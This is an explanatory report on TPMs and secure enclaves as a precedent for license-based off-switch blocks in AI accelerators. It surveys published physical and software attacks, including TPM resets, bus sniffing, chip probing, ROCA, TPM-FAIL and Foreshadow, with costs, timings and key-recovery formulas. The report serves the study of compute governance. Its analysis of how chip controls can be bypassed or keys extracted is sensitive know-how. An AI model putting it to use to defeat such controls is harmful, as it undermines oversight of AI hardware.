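# TPMs and secure enclaves as a model for off-switch blocks in AI chips: the record of physical attacks and the case for redundancy

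## What security chips, enclaves and off-switch blocks do

A trusted platform module (TPM) is a standardized security component that stores cryptographic keys, records how a computer started, and releases secrets only if that record is as expected. Most modern PCs have one, and Windows 11 requires it, according to Microsoft's *What's a Trusted Platform Module (TPM)?* Phones and servers have a similar component called a secure enclave, which is a protected area of a processor, or a security processor within it, meant to keep data and keys safe even from the machine's owner. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry consortium behind the TPM standard, says more than a billion devices include its technologies. Anyone can steal a laptop or buy a phone and take it apart, so these parts have to work even when an attacker has physical possession of them. Researchers have been taking security chips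 apart since the 1990s.

People who work on AI policy have more recently proposed using this kind of hardware to make AI chips stop working when their holders don't have permission to run them. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of security blocks into each AI accelerator, the specialized processor on which AI models train and run. Each block is a small circuit that enables a piece of essential logic only after checking a license, a signed message that permits a limited amount of use. An authorizer, perhaps a national regulator, holds the private signing key and issues the licenses. The chip stops when its licenses run out. It has to be off by default because a shutdown signal can't be relied on to reach a stolen chip in a shielded room with no internet connection.

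Petrie argues that putting thousands of security blocks in a chip helps keep it locked in hostile hands. Someone attacking a computer normally has to succeed only once, but here the attacker would have to get past every block without damaging the chip. That reasoning is sound if each block is as hard to get past as the one before, but the number of blocks matters much less if one trick works on all of them.

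TPMs and secure enclaves have the longest record for judging how off-switch blocks might hold up, though they are an imperfect match. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that work on chip security has mostly protected users from outsiders, whereas a chip that enforces rules on its own user has to treat that user as a possible attacker. They add that attackers would have much more reason to target existing components if AI governance came to depend on them.

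### What a TPM does

The TPM grew out of a weakness in antivirus software. *Trusted Platform Module Evolution* (Osborn and Challener, 2013) explains that malware can switch off any program that runs at its own privilege level, and that software has no good way of verifying itself. The industry wanted a place outside main memory to keep a trustworthy record, at an added cost of a dollar or less per PC. The resulting part is passive and only responds to commands from the computer's software. It can withhold only the use of its secrets and cannot stop the computer from running.

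A TPM has little storage space, so it keeps few keys permanently. One of these is the storage root key, whose private part never leaves the chip. When a program asks for a new key, the TPM generates one, encrypts it under the root key and returns the encrypted package, which the program can store on an ordinary disk. To use the key later, the program sends the package back and the TPM decrypts it internally. This saves space inside the chip, but anyone who learns the private part of the root key can open every package that depends on it.

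The record of how the computer started sits in registers that software cannot set directly. Software can only extend them, and with each new measurement the TPM computes

new = H(old || measurement)

Here || means joining two strings end to end, and H is a hash function. It turns any input into a number of fixed length (256 bits in current TPMs), and nobody can practically find two inputs that give the same number. The registers start at zero. Each piece of startup code hashes the next piece and extends a register with the result before the next piece runs. After three pieces with hashes a, b and c, the register holds H(H(H(0 || a) || b) || c). Changing any of the three pieces, or their order, changes the final number.

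If an attacker replaces the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system, the replacement's hash goes into the register before its first instruction runs. No later measurement can restore the old value. This works only if the first code to run is write-protected, as Osborn and Challener note, because it could otherwise report false hashes for everything after it. The registers must also return to zero only when the whole computer restarts, which *Not Discrete Enough* (Werling, Zahin and Seifert, 2025) describes as an assumption of the scheme.

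Sealing ties a secret to that record. The usual example is BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows. BitLocker encrypts the disk with one key and encrypts that key with another, the volume master key. It has the TPM seal the master key to the register values of a normal boot. At each boot, the TPM releases the master key only if the current values match those values.

A thief who moves the disk to another computer finds only encrypted data. If the thief installs a modified bootloader, the measurements change and the TPM withholds the key, as Microsoft's *BitLocker countermeasures* describes. BitLocker then asks for a long recovery key that the thief presumably lacks. The thief's simplest option is to switch the laptop on. In the default setup the owner types nothing before Windows starts, so the TPM releases the master key to the thief as it would to the owner, and the Windows login screen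 then has to keep the thief out.

An owner can add a PIN, which the TPM also checks before it releases the key. According to Microsoft's *TPM fundamentals*, Windows sets a TPM to lock after 32 wrong guesses and then allow one more every ten minutes. At that rate, trying all one million six-digit PINs would take about 19 years. But the limit works only while guesses have to pass through the TPM. *faulTPM* (Jacob, Werling and colleagues, 2023) found that once an attacker has copied out the TPM's secrets, BitLocker is no stronger than the PIN.

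Attestation uses the same record to prove to a remote party that a machine runs approved software. Suppose a company's server must check a laptop's software before letting it join the network. The server sends the laptop a nonce, a number used once. The laptop's TPM hashes the nonce together with its register values and signs the result with an attestation key, which is held inside the chip. The signature proves to the server that the chip is real and that the laptop runs approved software. Because the nonce is new each time, a laptop that has been tampered with cannot pass the check by resending an answer from before the tampering.

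All of this depends on the attestation key staying inside its chip. O'Gara and colleagues give the example of an AI governance scheme in which chips prove their location by responding quickly to signed challenges. An owner who could read the key out of one chip could load it onto another in a permitted country, and the second chip could then respond in place of the first.

### Where the secret sits and which wires leave the chip

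A discrete TPM is a separate chip on the circuit board. Its secrets are protected by whatever tamper resistance the manufacturer built in, often certified under Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products. But the chip must communicate with the processor over wires on the board. In the BitLocker example, the master key crosses those wires every time the computer starts, in readable form unless the software encrypts the exchange.

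A firmware TPM runs as software on a security processor inside the main chip, such as the AMD Secure Processor or Intel's Management Engine. No wire between the TPM and the processor crosses the board, so an eavesdropper would have to probe the silicon itself. As of 2023, Jacob and colleagues had not seen anyone do this to a firmware TPM. AMD's version does store its permanent data outside the main chip, encrypted, on the flash chip that also holds the computer's startup firmware. The keys to that data derive from a secret unique to each processor, so the data's security depends on how well the security processor protects that secret.

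A secure enclave can depend on hardware outside the main chip, as Apple's does. Apple's *The Secure Enclave* describes a dedicated processor inside the main chip, with a key, fused into each device during manufacturing, that even the enclave's own software cannot read. The enclave uses a region of the device's ordinary memory, so it encrypts what it writes there and checks for alterations when it reads the data back. Long-term secrets depend on a separate storage chip connected by dedicated wires, and newer devices also encrypt the traffic over those wires.

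Engineers disagree about which arrangement is safer. Many regard discrete TPMs as the gold standard because, on paper, they resist tampering. Werling and colleagues argue for putting the TPM inside the main chip, since that removes the wires an attacker can reach. Their argument is persuasive about the wires but applies less to the security processor, which then has to withstand attacks that a dedicated chip might resist better. Petrie proposes a narrower trust boundary than either design, with a security block that treats everything outside itself as untrusted, including the rest of its own chip.

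### How attackers get in

Physical attacks differ mainly in how far into the hardware the attacker has to go. In a listening attack, the attacker connects instruments to the wires between chips and reads the data passing over them. This requires no access to the inside of a chip, and encrypting the data on the wires defeats the simple form of the attack.

A side channel is information about a secret that leaks through timing, power use, emissions or memory traffic. A chip may draw slightly more power when it handles one value than another, or take slightly longer to finish a calculation. Each measurement reveals very little, but an attacker who collects enough may be able to work out the key. Designers respond by making operations take the same time and draw similar power whatever the data.

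In a fault injection attack, the attacker disturbs a chip with voltage, electromagnetic pulses or a laser to cause a useful error. Apple warns that electronics can malfunction outside their proper range of voltage and frequency, which may let an attacker get past security controls. Its enclave contains monitoring circuits that can tolerate a wider range than the rest of the enclave and that stop the enclave's clocks when they detect a voltage or frequency outside the limits.

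The most thorough approach is to open the chip. An attacker may photograph the circuits to learn the design or touch internal wires with fine probes. With a focused ion beam, which can also image circuits, the attacker can cut connections and add new ones. Skorobogatov (2011), in *Physical Attacks on Tamper Resistance*, called this "chip-level surgery".

Skorobogatov classified attacks on chips by how much damage they do. Non-invasive attacks leave the chip intact, need only moderately sophisticated equipment and normally leave no evidence. Semi-invasive attacks remove the chip's packaging without penetrating the circuits, usually to expose them to light or a laser. Invasive attacks need expensive tools, skill and time, and they leave traces or destroy the device.

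A laptop thief doesn't care whether an attack leaves traces, but a company or government that has promised to keep its AI chips under license and expects inspections may care a great deal. O'Gara and colleagues therefore distinguish tamper-resistant measures, which make an attack too expensive for some attackers, from tamper-evident ones, which don't prevent tampering but let an inspector detect it quickly and cheaply.

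O'Gara and colleagues report that electron microscopes and focused ion beams are getting cheaper, but that smaller features and additional metal layers make it harder for an attacker to find the right spot on a modern chip. It is hard to say whether attacks on AI accelerators are becoming easier or harder overall because, they note, nobody had extensively tested existing tamper protections on chips of that class when they wrote.

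### Checking a signature without a secret

Only some security checks require a secret on the device. In symmetric cryptography, the same key creates and checks a message's authentication code. A chip that verifies licenses this way must contain the key, and anyone who extracts it can create valid licenses.

In a public-key signature scheme, the signer uses a private key to compute a signature from a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits the message, but cannot feasibly sign a different message or work out the private key. In the off-switch proposal, the authorizer keeps the private key and the chip contains only the public key. An attacker who read every transistor of the license-checking circuit would find only the public key, which the authorizer could safely publish, so there is, in Petrie's words, "no secret to extract". Each security block also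 sends out a nonce, which the license must cover, so that an old license cannot be reused.

The public key still needs protection against replacement, because a chip holding an attacker's public key would accept licenses signed with the attacker's private key. Petrie therefore proposes building the key into the circuit at manufacture. The authorizer's private key must also stay secret, since anyone who steals it can license as many chips as they like. The arrangement also assumes that nobody can compute the private key from the public one, which a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could do for the signature schemes in common use. The Trusted Computing Group added a quantum-resistant signature scheme for attestation keys to its TPM standard in March 2026, and Petrie recommends that some security blocks use such schemes too.

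### Two distinctions

Key extraction means obtaining a secret key stored in a device. Bypass means making a device skip or wrongly pass a check, without learning any secret. O'Gara and colleagues draw much the same distinction between copying a private key and altering or circumventing what the hardware does.

Whoever holds an extracted key can use it elsewhere, long after the device has been returned, and those who rely on the key may never find out. A bypass works only on the machine itself, and the attacker may have to repeat it at every start. For the thief with the encrypted laptop, a bypass is useful only if it makes the TPM release the disk key, since the data are unreadable without it. In a locked AI chip, however, all the computing circuits are present and working, so an attacker who gets past the checks needs nothing more. Removing the stored secret prevents extraction but not bypass,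 so Petrie's own list of threats to the security blocks includes fault injection and circuit editing.

Attacks also differ in how much they cost to repeat after the first success. Suppose an attack costs F to develop and c to carry out on each device. Breaking n devices then costs F + nc. The value of c is high when each device needs its own session at the workbench, and close to zero when a flaw or key, once found, works on every device of that type.

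Apple's chips contain a key unique to each device and another shared by all devices with the same model of chip. Extracting the first exposes only that device, while extracting the second once would be enough for all of them. Petrie likewise recommends that any security blocks that store secrets each hold a different one, so that scanning one block does not unlock many.

Skorobogatov reports how long it took to extract an encryption key from a family of configurable chips for military use. Each method required between a week and a month of initial evaluation. After that, an invasive attack took a day per key, and power measurement with commercial tools took between ten minutes and an hour. Petrie aims to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more. If 10,000 chips of the kind Skorobogatov describes each held a different key, an attacker with one workbench would need about 27 years for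 the invasive attack, but only ten weeks of continuous work for power measurement at ten minutes per key. If all the chips held the same key, the attacker would need to extract it only once.

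## Separate TPM chips, 1996 to 2026: opened, reset and listened to

In the mid-1990s, pay-TV companies, phone networks and electronic cash designers relied on smartcards, plastic cards containing a small processor and some memory, to keep keys secret from the people who carried them. Vendors claimed that the chips resisted tampering, but for a long time hardly anyone tested the claim. *Tamper Resistance* (Anderson and Kuhn, 1996) described what attackers could already do. Pharmacy supplies costing $30 were enough to expose a card's chip and leave it working, and several undergraduates had done it. One card vendor's marketing director had said there was simply no demand for anything really sophisticated.

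Subscribers defeated some early cards without opening them. Broadcasters issued these cards with every channel enabled, then sent signals to switch off the channels a subscriber hadn't paid for. Subscribers learned to stop those signals from changing the card, so they could cancel their subscriptions and keep watching. Petrie's off-by-default design avoids this problem.

Anderson and Kuhn also reported an attack on a much more secure chip. A European signals security agency had called the Dallas Semiconductor DS5000 series the most secure processors on general sale, and payment terminals and pay-TV systems used one model, the DS5002FP. This chip stored its programs in ordinary external memory, encrypted under a key unique to each device. Kuhn sent altered data down the wires between the chip and its memory, watched how the chip reacted, and eventually got it to output everything it held.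 He did this without opening the chip or breaking the ciphers.

Kuhn developed the attack in a student laboratory in less than three months, using an ordinary PC and about $300 of parts. It recovered all the secrets of some pay-TV systems and opened a code lock that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security had set as a challenge. IBM engineers had ranked attackers from clever outsiders up to funded organizations with teams of specialists, and Kuhn's attack belonged in the lowest class.

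Anderson and Kuhn found examples of protection against a funded organization only in the nuclear business. They concluded that keeping a key from such an opponent with near certainty takes explosives and guards. Detecting tampering is easier, and treaty monitors had done it by setting sensors in concrete and making surprise inspections. A senior agency official who read a draft told them that no one can keep a chip's contents from a capable, motivated opponent, and that "at most one can impose cost and delay".

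Anderson and Kuhn advised engineers to build systems that survive the loss of a moderate number of devices. They thought public-key methods could help somewhat by reducing the secrets shared across a whole system to a few heavily protected signing keys.

### Opening a TPM in 2010

In February 2010 Christopher Tarnovsky, a former US Army computer-security specialist who ran a small chip-analysis company, showed a conference near Washington that he could read the contents of an Infineon security chip. It belonged to a family of chips used in Infineon's TPMs, satellite TV equipment and Microsoft's Xbox 360. Infineon was the largest maker of TPMs, and the research firm IDC estimated that up to 100 million PCs and servers contained a TPM, counting all manufacturers.

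The TPM that Tarnovsky attacked had far better defenses than a 1996 smartcard. A fine wire mesh covered the surface and disabled the chip if anyone broke it, sensors detected light, and data stayed encrypted everywhere except in the processing core. Tarnovsky practiced on chips he bought for pennies apiece. He used a focused ion beam to get through the mesh without breaking its circuits, then read the unencrypted traffic at the core. According to Route Fifty's *Engineer shows how to crack a 'secure' TPM chip*, he had obtained almost all of the code from a TPM and said he could reach every key on the chip.

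Route Fifty reports that the work took six months and that the commercial price of such a project is about $200,000. *Researcher Cracks Security Of Widely Used Computer Chip* (Wilson, 2010) reports that it took nine months and that microscope time cost $350 an hour. Tarnovsky said he spent most of the time learning how to do it, and that "once you know what to do, it's not incredibly hard". Repeating the attack took six or seven hours.

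Each further chip therefore cost about $2,100 to $2,450, if the microscope ran throughout. Ten thousand chips with different keys would cost more than $20 million and take one workbench about seven or eight years, running around the clock. That would be a serious obstacle for a criminal, but less of one for a government with several workbenches.

Tarnovsky told Wilson that Infineon had first called the attack impossible, then stopped replying when he sent video and code. But in CBS News' *PC Security Chip Hacked*, Infineon said it had known from its own testing that such an attack was possible, and considered the risk manageable because of the skill required. "You are just attacking one computer," said Joerg Borchert, who ran security chips at Infineon. The Trusted Computing Group replied that it had never claimed a physical attack was impossible for someone with enough time, equipment and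 money.

Borchert's answer is reasonable for a laptop whose keys unlock nothing else, but weaker for anything that all the chips in a family share. Route Fifty pointed out that someone who copied the manufacturer's code from one chip could use it to make counterfeits, possibly with backdoors.

### Clearing the record while the computer runs

By the time Tarnovsky opened the Infineon chip, researchers already knew a way to defeat a TPM without opening its package. In July 2004 Bernhard Kauer's group at the Technical University of Dresden noticed that software could reset a version 1.1 TPM without restarting the computer. The manufacturer had included this reset for maintenance.

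A reset breaks the assumption that the TPM's registers return to zero only when the whole computer restarts. Suppose again that a normal start produces measurements a, b and c. A computer running an attacker's software will have a different number in its register. But if the attacker can zero the register while that software keeps running, the software can then send a, b and c to the TPM, and the register will end at the same number as after a normal start.

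The measurements aren't secret, and the TPM can't independently check the computer's state. An attacker can therefore bypass the check on the startup record by sending the TPM the measurements from a genuine start. The TPM will then release a sealed disk key, even to a thief, or sign a statement that the machine runs approved software.

Kauer published the finding in *OSLO* in 2007. It had done little harm, because no product used sealing or attestation with version 1.1 chips. But Microsoft had by then built BitLocker into Windows Vista, and Kauer had also reset other TPMs through their wiring. He presumed that a similar method would work on any TPM, and acknowledged that the Trusted Computing Group did not claim to protect against hardware attacks.

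In an undergraduate thesis at Dartmouth College, *A Security Assessment of Trusted Platform Modules*, Sparks (2007) repeated the reset on an IBM desktop with three inches of wire. Sparks blamed the weakness on the standard's requirement that TPMs be cheap, which had kept its hardware security requirements low. IBM sold a secure coprocessor with much stronger physical protection, but it cost too much to put in every PC.

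Kauer proposed a remedy that uses a feature of newer processors, which can start a fresh record in a special TPM register by sending signals that ordinary software cannot produce. A plain reset leaves that register at a different starting value, so an attacker who resets the TPM can't forge a convincing record there. By default, BitLocker relies on ordinary registers instead.

Researchers kept finding this weakness. *A Bad Dream* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2018) describes two attacks that reset and forged the record by exploiting how computers sleep and wake. One of them used a flaw in the TPM 2.0 standard itself. *TPM GPIO fail* (dotat.at, 2024) showed that software alone could reset a discrete TPM, whereas earlier work by the same researchers had required a pair of tweezers.

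In 2025 Werling and colleagues tried the hardware reset on a Lenovo laptop and a desktop with a recent ASRock motherboard. Both ran Windows 11 with BitLocker's default settings and had Infineon TPM 2.0 chips. The attacker needed brief access to the circuit board, the ability to start the computer from a USB stick, and equipment costing between nothing and $5. The researchers got the disk's master key in under ten minutes on each machine and could then read and change every file.

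Encrypting the traffic between the processor and the TPM doesn't stop this attack, because the attacker's own operating system is at one end of the connection and can set up the encryption properly. Werling and colleagues also dismiss startup passwords, which an attacker can often clear with simple tools. The attack may fail on some computers because they tie the TPM's reset too firmly to the whole system's. Two machines are a small sample, but their designs were very different and the attack worked on both.

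### Listening to the wires

An attacker can also capture the key as it crosses the circuit board, without altering the TPM's record. In 2005 Kursawe, Schellekens and Preneel, in *Analyzing trusted platform communication*, attached a laboratory logic analyzer to an IBM desktop and recorded the commands passing between the computer and its TPM. They didn't extract a key, but they judged the TPM itself reasonably tamper-resistant and its communication channel comparatively insecure. They also predicted that someone would make a TPM act as if the computer had restarted.

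By 2019 an attacker no longer needed a laboratory instrument. Pulse Security's *Extracting BitLocker keys from a TPM* (2019) describes taking the master key from an HP laptop and from a Microsoft Surface Pro 3, the second with a programmable circuit board that cost about 40 New Zealand dollars. Opening the Surface was the hardest part and broke its screen. The TPM 2.0 standard already allowed the traffic to be encrypted, but Windows didn't turn encryption on. The security company Sophos thought the most important finding was that the setup was cheap and relatively simple.

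Microsoft told Pulse Security that it already knew of the problem, which applied to all discrete TPMs, and closed the case. It said that BitLocker's default configuration did not cover this kind of attack and that customers worried about it should require a PIN or similar before startup. Microsoft had been giving that advice since 2008. Its documentation described the attacker as someone with skill and lengthy physical access.

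*Beating Bitlocker In 43 Seconds* (Fabio, 2024) describes how a hardware hacker known as stacksmashing got past BitLocker disk encryption in 43 seconds with less than $10 of hardware. That time excludes designing the device and learning the laptop's layout, which an attacker does once per model. Meanwhile, Nurmi, at the security company WithSecure, had shown that attackers could also listen to a second common type of connection, so manufacturers couldn't avoid the problem by switching from one to the other.

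Werling and colleagues list prices of $1,499 for a professional analyzer, $97 for a programmable board and about $10 for the newest tools. They dispute the Trusted Computing Group's view that passive attacks usually take less effort than active ones. Listening, a passive attack, requires reliable contact with every relevant wire, while their active attack, a reset, requires only one connection and then runs in software. The price of equipment for either attack now hardly matters, and the attacker's main expense is getting the laptop.

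Listening would gain an attacker little against Petrie's off-switch design, since the licenses sent to the chip aren't secret and can't be reused.

### Inside or outside the main chip

Moving the TPM into the main chip takes these wires off the board. According to the web article *tpm sniffing*, Intel has done this on some models since the mid-2010s, with the connection between the TPM and the processor running entirely inside the processor's package. Werling and colleagues favor this arrangement. They concede that researchers have attacked firmware TPMs too, but think there are fundamentally fewer practical ways to do so.

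Supporters of discrete chips point to their tamper resistance, and Kursawe and colleagues accepted much of this even as they showed how exposed the wires were. They wrote that integrating the TPM into another chip would make eavesdropping harder and more expensive, but would also make the TPM much harder for outsiders to evaluate and might make it harder for manufacturers to protect against attacks on the chip itself. Jacob and colleagues later confirmed the concern about protection by breaking into AMD's security processor in faulTPM. Both arrangements can also be vulnerable to side channels. TPM-FAIL reported timing leaks in Intel's firmware TPM and a discrete chip from STMicroelectronics.

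*Hello Again* (Seifert, 2026) weakens the case for integration, which Seifert had earlier helped to make. Seifert points out that most firmware TPMs, like AMD's, keep the count of wrong PIN guesses on the board's flash chip with their other permanent data. An attacker who can restore an old copy of that data also restores the old count, and can then keep guessing.

Newer computers guard against this with a counter in the flash chip that should only go up. Seifert found that flash chips from Winbond, which has over a quarter of the market, leak the key protecting that counter when an attacker disturbs their voltage. AMD's controller also failed to check that the counter had gone up. On two AMD desktops without the counter, restoring an old copy of the data was enough for the attack to work.

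These flaws matter because nearly everyone in this dispute recommends a PIN as the remedy. A PIN defeats both the reset and simple listening by a thief, but Seifert's method cuts the maximum time needed to find a six-digit PIN from 19 years to 20 days.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Windows BitLocker加密被破！原本破解要19年* (2026) that the team, from the Technical University of Berlin, tested the attack on a Framework laptop with an Intel processor. The attack took 236 guesses and just under seven minutes to find a six-digit PIN that the researchers had chosen in advance. That is about 1.8 seconds per guess, consistent with the 20-day figure for a million possible PINs.

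AMD issued a security advisory. *AMD and Winbond vulnerabilities let attackers brute-force BitLocker PINs* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the AMD machines probably need new firmware and that machines with the affected Winbond chips need new hardware. A longer PIN would help in the meantime. At the measured speed, trying every eight-digit PIN would take about five and a half years, and trying every ten-digit PIN would take about 550 years.

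Even a long PIN doesn't protect against someone who knows it. Quéré's *Privescing a Laptop with BitLocker + PIN* describes an employee who is allowed to use a company laptop and wants full control of it. The employee types the correct PIN, intercepts the key and unlocks the disk. Kauer raised the same problem in 2007 for copy protection, which has to work against the device's owner. An AI chip that enforces a license on its holder also has this problem, so a PIN, the best remedy for stolen laptops, would do little to protect it.

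According to a 2024 talk at the Open Source Firmware Conference, a discrete TPM makes the root keys difficult to extract, but its position outside the processor exposes it to a different class of practical attacks. Tarnovsky needed at least six months and an ion beam to get inside an Infineon chip. Werling and colleagues attacked two computers that also had Infineon TPMs, but they reset the chips from outside, which bypassed any defenses against opening them. The TPMs then released the disk keys in the normal way.

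## Flaws in certified chips, 2017 to 2026: one design, many devices

Most of the attacks on separate TPM chips required hands-on work on each computer. From 2017 onward, researchers also found flaws shared by entire product lines, so a method developed on one device applied to every device with the same code or circuit. Several of these products had passed formal security evaluations.

### What a certificate covers

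Makers of discrete TPMs, bank cards and passport chips usually have them evaluated under Common Criteria. A protection profile lists what a type of product must withstand. An accredited laboratory tests a particular version of the product, and a public body such as Germany's Federal Office for Information Security then issues a certificate. The certificate gives an evaluation assurance level, such as EAL 4 or EAL 5. A higher level means a more thorough evaluation, but not necessarily a more secure product.

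The evaluation includes a vulnerability assessment, graded from 1 to 5. Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, reports that Infineon's TPMs passed at level 4 and its other security chips at level 5. He calls the process tedious and extremely time-consuming, and says the delays leave manufacturers selling technology that can look outdated. Manufacturers also have good reason to keep these chips simple, since a simple design is easier to check.

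### Weak keys from a certified library

An RSA private key consists of two large secret prime numbers, and the public key contains their product. Anyone who can split the product back into its primes has the private key, but nobody can do this in practice if the primes are random and long enough. In 2017 Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, showed that a software library on Infineon's security chips had been choosing primes from a far smaller set than it should. The flaw became known as ROCA. Every prime had the form

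p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

M is a fixed number for each range of key lengths, and anyone can calculate it. Only k and a vary from one prime to the next, and both are small because M is almost as large as p. For a 512-bit key, the library chose each prime from about 2^99 possibilities when there should have been about 2^256. That is still too many to try, but the researchers adapted an existing method that finds a whole prime once part of it is known.

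They did this without seeing Infineon's code. They noticed odd statistical patterns in a large number of keys exported from smartcards and worked out the formula from those. Infineon most likely chose this formula to speed up key generation, which is slow on a smartcard.

An attacker needed only the public key and never had to touch the device. At 2017 prices for rented computers, a 1024-bit key cost at most $76 to break and a 2048-bit key, then the most common length, at most about $40,000. The average cost was half the maximum, so breaking 10,000 different 2048-bit keys would have cost about $200 million. An attacker who already owned enough computers and paid only for electricity might have spent less than $5 million.

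The researchers estimated that at least tens of millions of devices were affected, including identity cards, passports, TPMs, and tokens for logging in or signing software. In a sample of Estonian identity cards, more than half of the citizens' cards had weak keys, as did all of those issued to "e-residents", foreigners who use the country's online services. Among 41 laptops with various TPMs, about 24% produced weak keys. Nemec and colleagues warned that breaking a TPM's key might expose a BitLocker disk key even when the owner had set a PIN.

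Checking whether a key was weak took microseconds, which helped owners but also let attackers pick out the keys worth breaking. The researchers found 237 breakable keys belonging to developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, and confirmed that some of the accounts could change other people's software projects. In November 2017 Estonia suspended 760,000 identity cards. *Flaw crippling millions of crypto keys is worse than first disclosed* (Goodin, 2017) reports that cryptographers had just said the attack was considerably easier than its discoverers first reported.

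The library had been in certified products since at least 2012, some of them at EAL 5+. Nemec and colleagues say that Infineon supplied only compiled code, not source code, even for certification. That may help explain why nobody noticed the formula, though the researchers found it with less access than the evaluators had. Developers also had security reasons for choosing the library, because Infineon had designed it to resist side-channel and fault-injection attacks.

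### Signatures that gave away the key

ROCA didn't affect elliptic-curve signatures, which many security chips use as well. In the common version, called ECDSA, the chip picks a fresh secret number t for every signature and computes

s = (h + r × d) / t mod n

Here h is the hash of the message, d is the private key, r is a number calculated from t, and n is a fixed public number. (Division mod n is a form of division that always gives a whole number.) The signature consists of r and s. Anyone who receives it knows everything in the formula except t and d, so a person who also learned t could rearrange it to get the private key:

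d = (s × t − h) / r mod n

The chip therefore has to protect t as carefully as the key. If even a few bits of t leak, an attacker who collects enough signatures can combine the leaked bits and calculate d.

*TPM-FAIL* (Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues, 2019) reported timing leaks of this kind in Intel's firmware TPM and a discrete chip from STMicroelectronics. Both took slightly less time to sign when t was small. Using only software on the same computer, the researchers recovered a private key from Intel's TPM in under two minutes, after about 1,300 signatures. They recovered the STMicroelectronics chip's key after fewer than 40,000. Their most precise measurements required control of the operating system, but a TPM is supposed to keep its keys safe even then.

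Moghimi and colleagues also attacked a server that stored its login key in an Intel TPM. They recovered the key by timing 45,000 connections from another computer on the same local network. They point out that a program can be less secure with a leaky TPM than without one.

The STMicroelectronics chip was certified at EAL 4+, under a protection profile that required resistance to timing attacks. Moghimi and colleagues concluded that certified devices need more outside scrutiny and that evaluations should be more transparent.

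Roche, who works at the French security company NinjaLab, found a similar leak in Infineon's code five years later, though exploiting it took a physical attack. His main target was the YubiKey 5, a small USB device with an Infineon security chip that people use to prove their identity to websites. The duration of one step of the ECDSA calculation depended on t, and Roche could observe this in the chip's electromagnetic emissions.

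The attacker has to open the YubiKey's case and record the chip's emissions for a few minutes. Roche estimates that the equipment costs about €10,000, including a computer. For the YubiKey itself he used a better oscilloscope, which added about €30,000, but he was confident that the cheaper one would have been enough. Calculating the key afterward took about 24 hours, and he thought better software could bring this below one hour. Each recording lets the attacker copy the YubiKey for only one website account, and logging in may still require the owner's password.

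Developing the attack took far longer. Roche worked on it on and off for two years and at one point abandoned it. He learned how Infineon's code behaved by studying a cheap smartcard that had a similar chip and, unlike a YubiKey, let him choose the keys. Like Tarnovsky, he benefited from a manufacturer reusing its designs.

Once someone has done that work, giving each device its own key adds little protection. At five minutes per device, one workbench could make the recordings for 10,000 devices in about five weeks, not counting the time to open them. Tarnovsky's method would take seven or eight years for the same number of devices.

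Roche demonstrated the full attack on a YubiKey 5Ci and on the smartcard. He also saw signs of the same calculation in a newer Infineon security chip and an Infineon TPM, and he listed all the company's TPMs from the SLB96xx series onward as affected. Infineon neither confirmed nor denied this. He suspected that electronic passports, cryptocurrency wallets and cars with Infineon chips might be vulnerable too, but hadn't tested them. Biometric Update's *Side-channel vulnerability found in legacy Yubikey firmware* reports that Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, listed three more product lines as affected, including one with fingerprint readers.

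Other manufacturers' chips have had the same kind of weakness. In 2021 NinjaLab extracted a key from Google's Titan security key, which used a chip from NXP, after about ten hours with the device. Such a leak would reveal nothing in a security block that only checks licenses, but a design mistake repeated in every block might still let an attacker defeat them all.

### What about 80 evaluations missed

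Roche estimates that the flaw in Infineon's code went unnoticed for 14 years, during which the chips and the faulty part of the library passed about 80 Common Criteria evaluations. That many misses would be unlikely if each evaluation were a fresh attempt to find mistakes. If each had even a 5% chance of finding the flaw, independently of the others, the chance that all 80 would miss it is 0.95^80, or less than 2%.

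The evaluations were probably far from independent. Many covered new versions of products that laboratories had already approved. Roche knew of no earlier side-channel attack on the algorithm Infineon used, a version of Euclid's method for finding common divisors. He quotes Aldaya, García and Brumley, who wrote in 2020 that, as far as they knew, people considered it safe for this kind of use. An evaluator who shared that view would have had little reason to examine the algorithm closely, even in repeated evaluations.

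Limited access to the code doesn't explain this case as well as it might explain ROCA. Roche says that evaluation laboratories can see the source code, which is why he left them to check Infineon's repair. The laboratories may therefore have had access to the faulty code for years.

Certification still has some value. Roche tried and failed to find a flaw in the most demanding part of Infineon's signature calculation, and he needed two years to exploit the weakness he did find. He advised people to keep using their YubiKeys, because signing in with one is still safer than signing in without one.

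### One stolen key for any number of false enclaves

In ROCA and in Roche's attack, someone who wanted many keys had to spend computing or workbench time on each one. A 2018 attack on Intel's enclaves showed that a single key could be enough.

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) let a program run in a secure enclave on an ordinary processor, out of reach of even the operating system. A company could use an enclave to process confidential data on a server it didn't own. Before sending the data, it would ask for an attestation that a genuine enclave was running the expected program. Intel supplied a separate enclave that held the machine's attestation key and signed these attestations.

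Modern processors save time by starting to carry out instructions before they have finished checking whether a program is allowed to run them. If it isn't, the processor throws away the results, but the discarded work leaves traces in the cache, a small, fast memory inside the processor. A program can detect those traces by timing how long it takes to read data. In 2018 Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues used this effect to read the contents of SGX enclaves (*Foreshadow*).

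The attack ran entirely in software. Its basic form worked from an ordinary program with no special privileges, and control of the operating system made it more reliable. It didn't require a mistake in the targeted enclave, or even that the enclave be running. The researchers took the attestation key from Intel's signing enclave and used it to sign statements for programs running outside any enclave. Intel's attestation service accepted the forgeries.

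The theft of one key had such wide effects because Intel had made attestations anonymous to protect privacy. An attestation showed that a genuine SGX processor had signed it, but not which one, so the recipient couldn't tell whether a thousand attestations came from a thousand real enclaves or from a thousand fakes using the same stolen key. *Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2019) explains that the fakes would keep passing until Intel revoked the key.

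Intel would first have to learn that someone had stolen the key. Van Bulck and colleagues thought the attack was unlikely to be detectable, since it leaves no traces in typical log files. A thief could take a key from their own computer and use it to deceive people who believed they were dealing with a different machine.

In 2022, after Intel had dealt with Foreshadow, an attack called ÆPIC Leak used an unrelated processor bug to obtain the keys for forging attestations again, according to defuse.ca's *Risk analysis of Intel SGX and other TEEs*. TEE.fail, a later physical attack on servers, also extracted attestation keys.

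### Updates, replacements and a flaw that no update can fix

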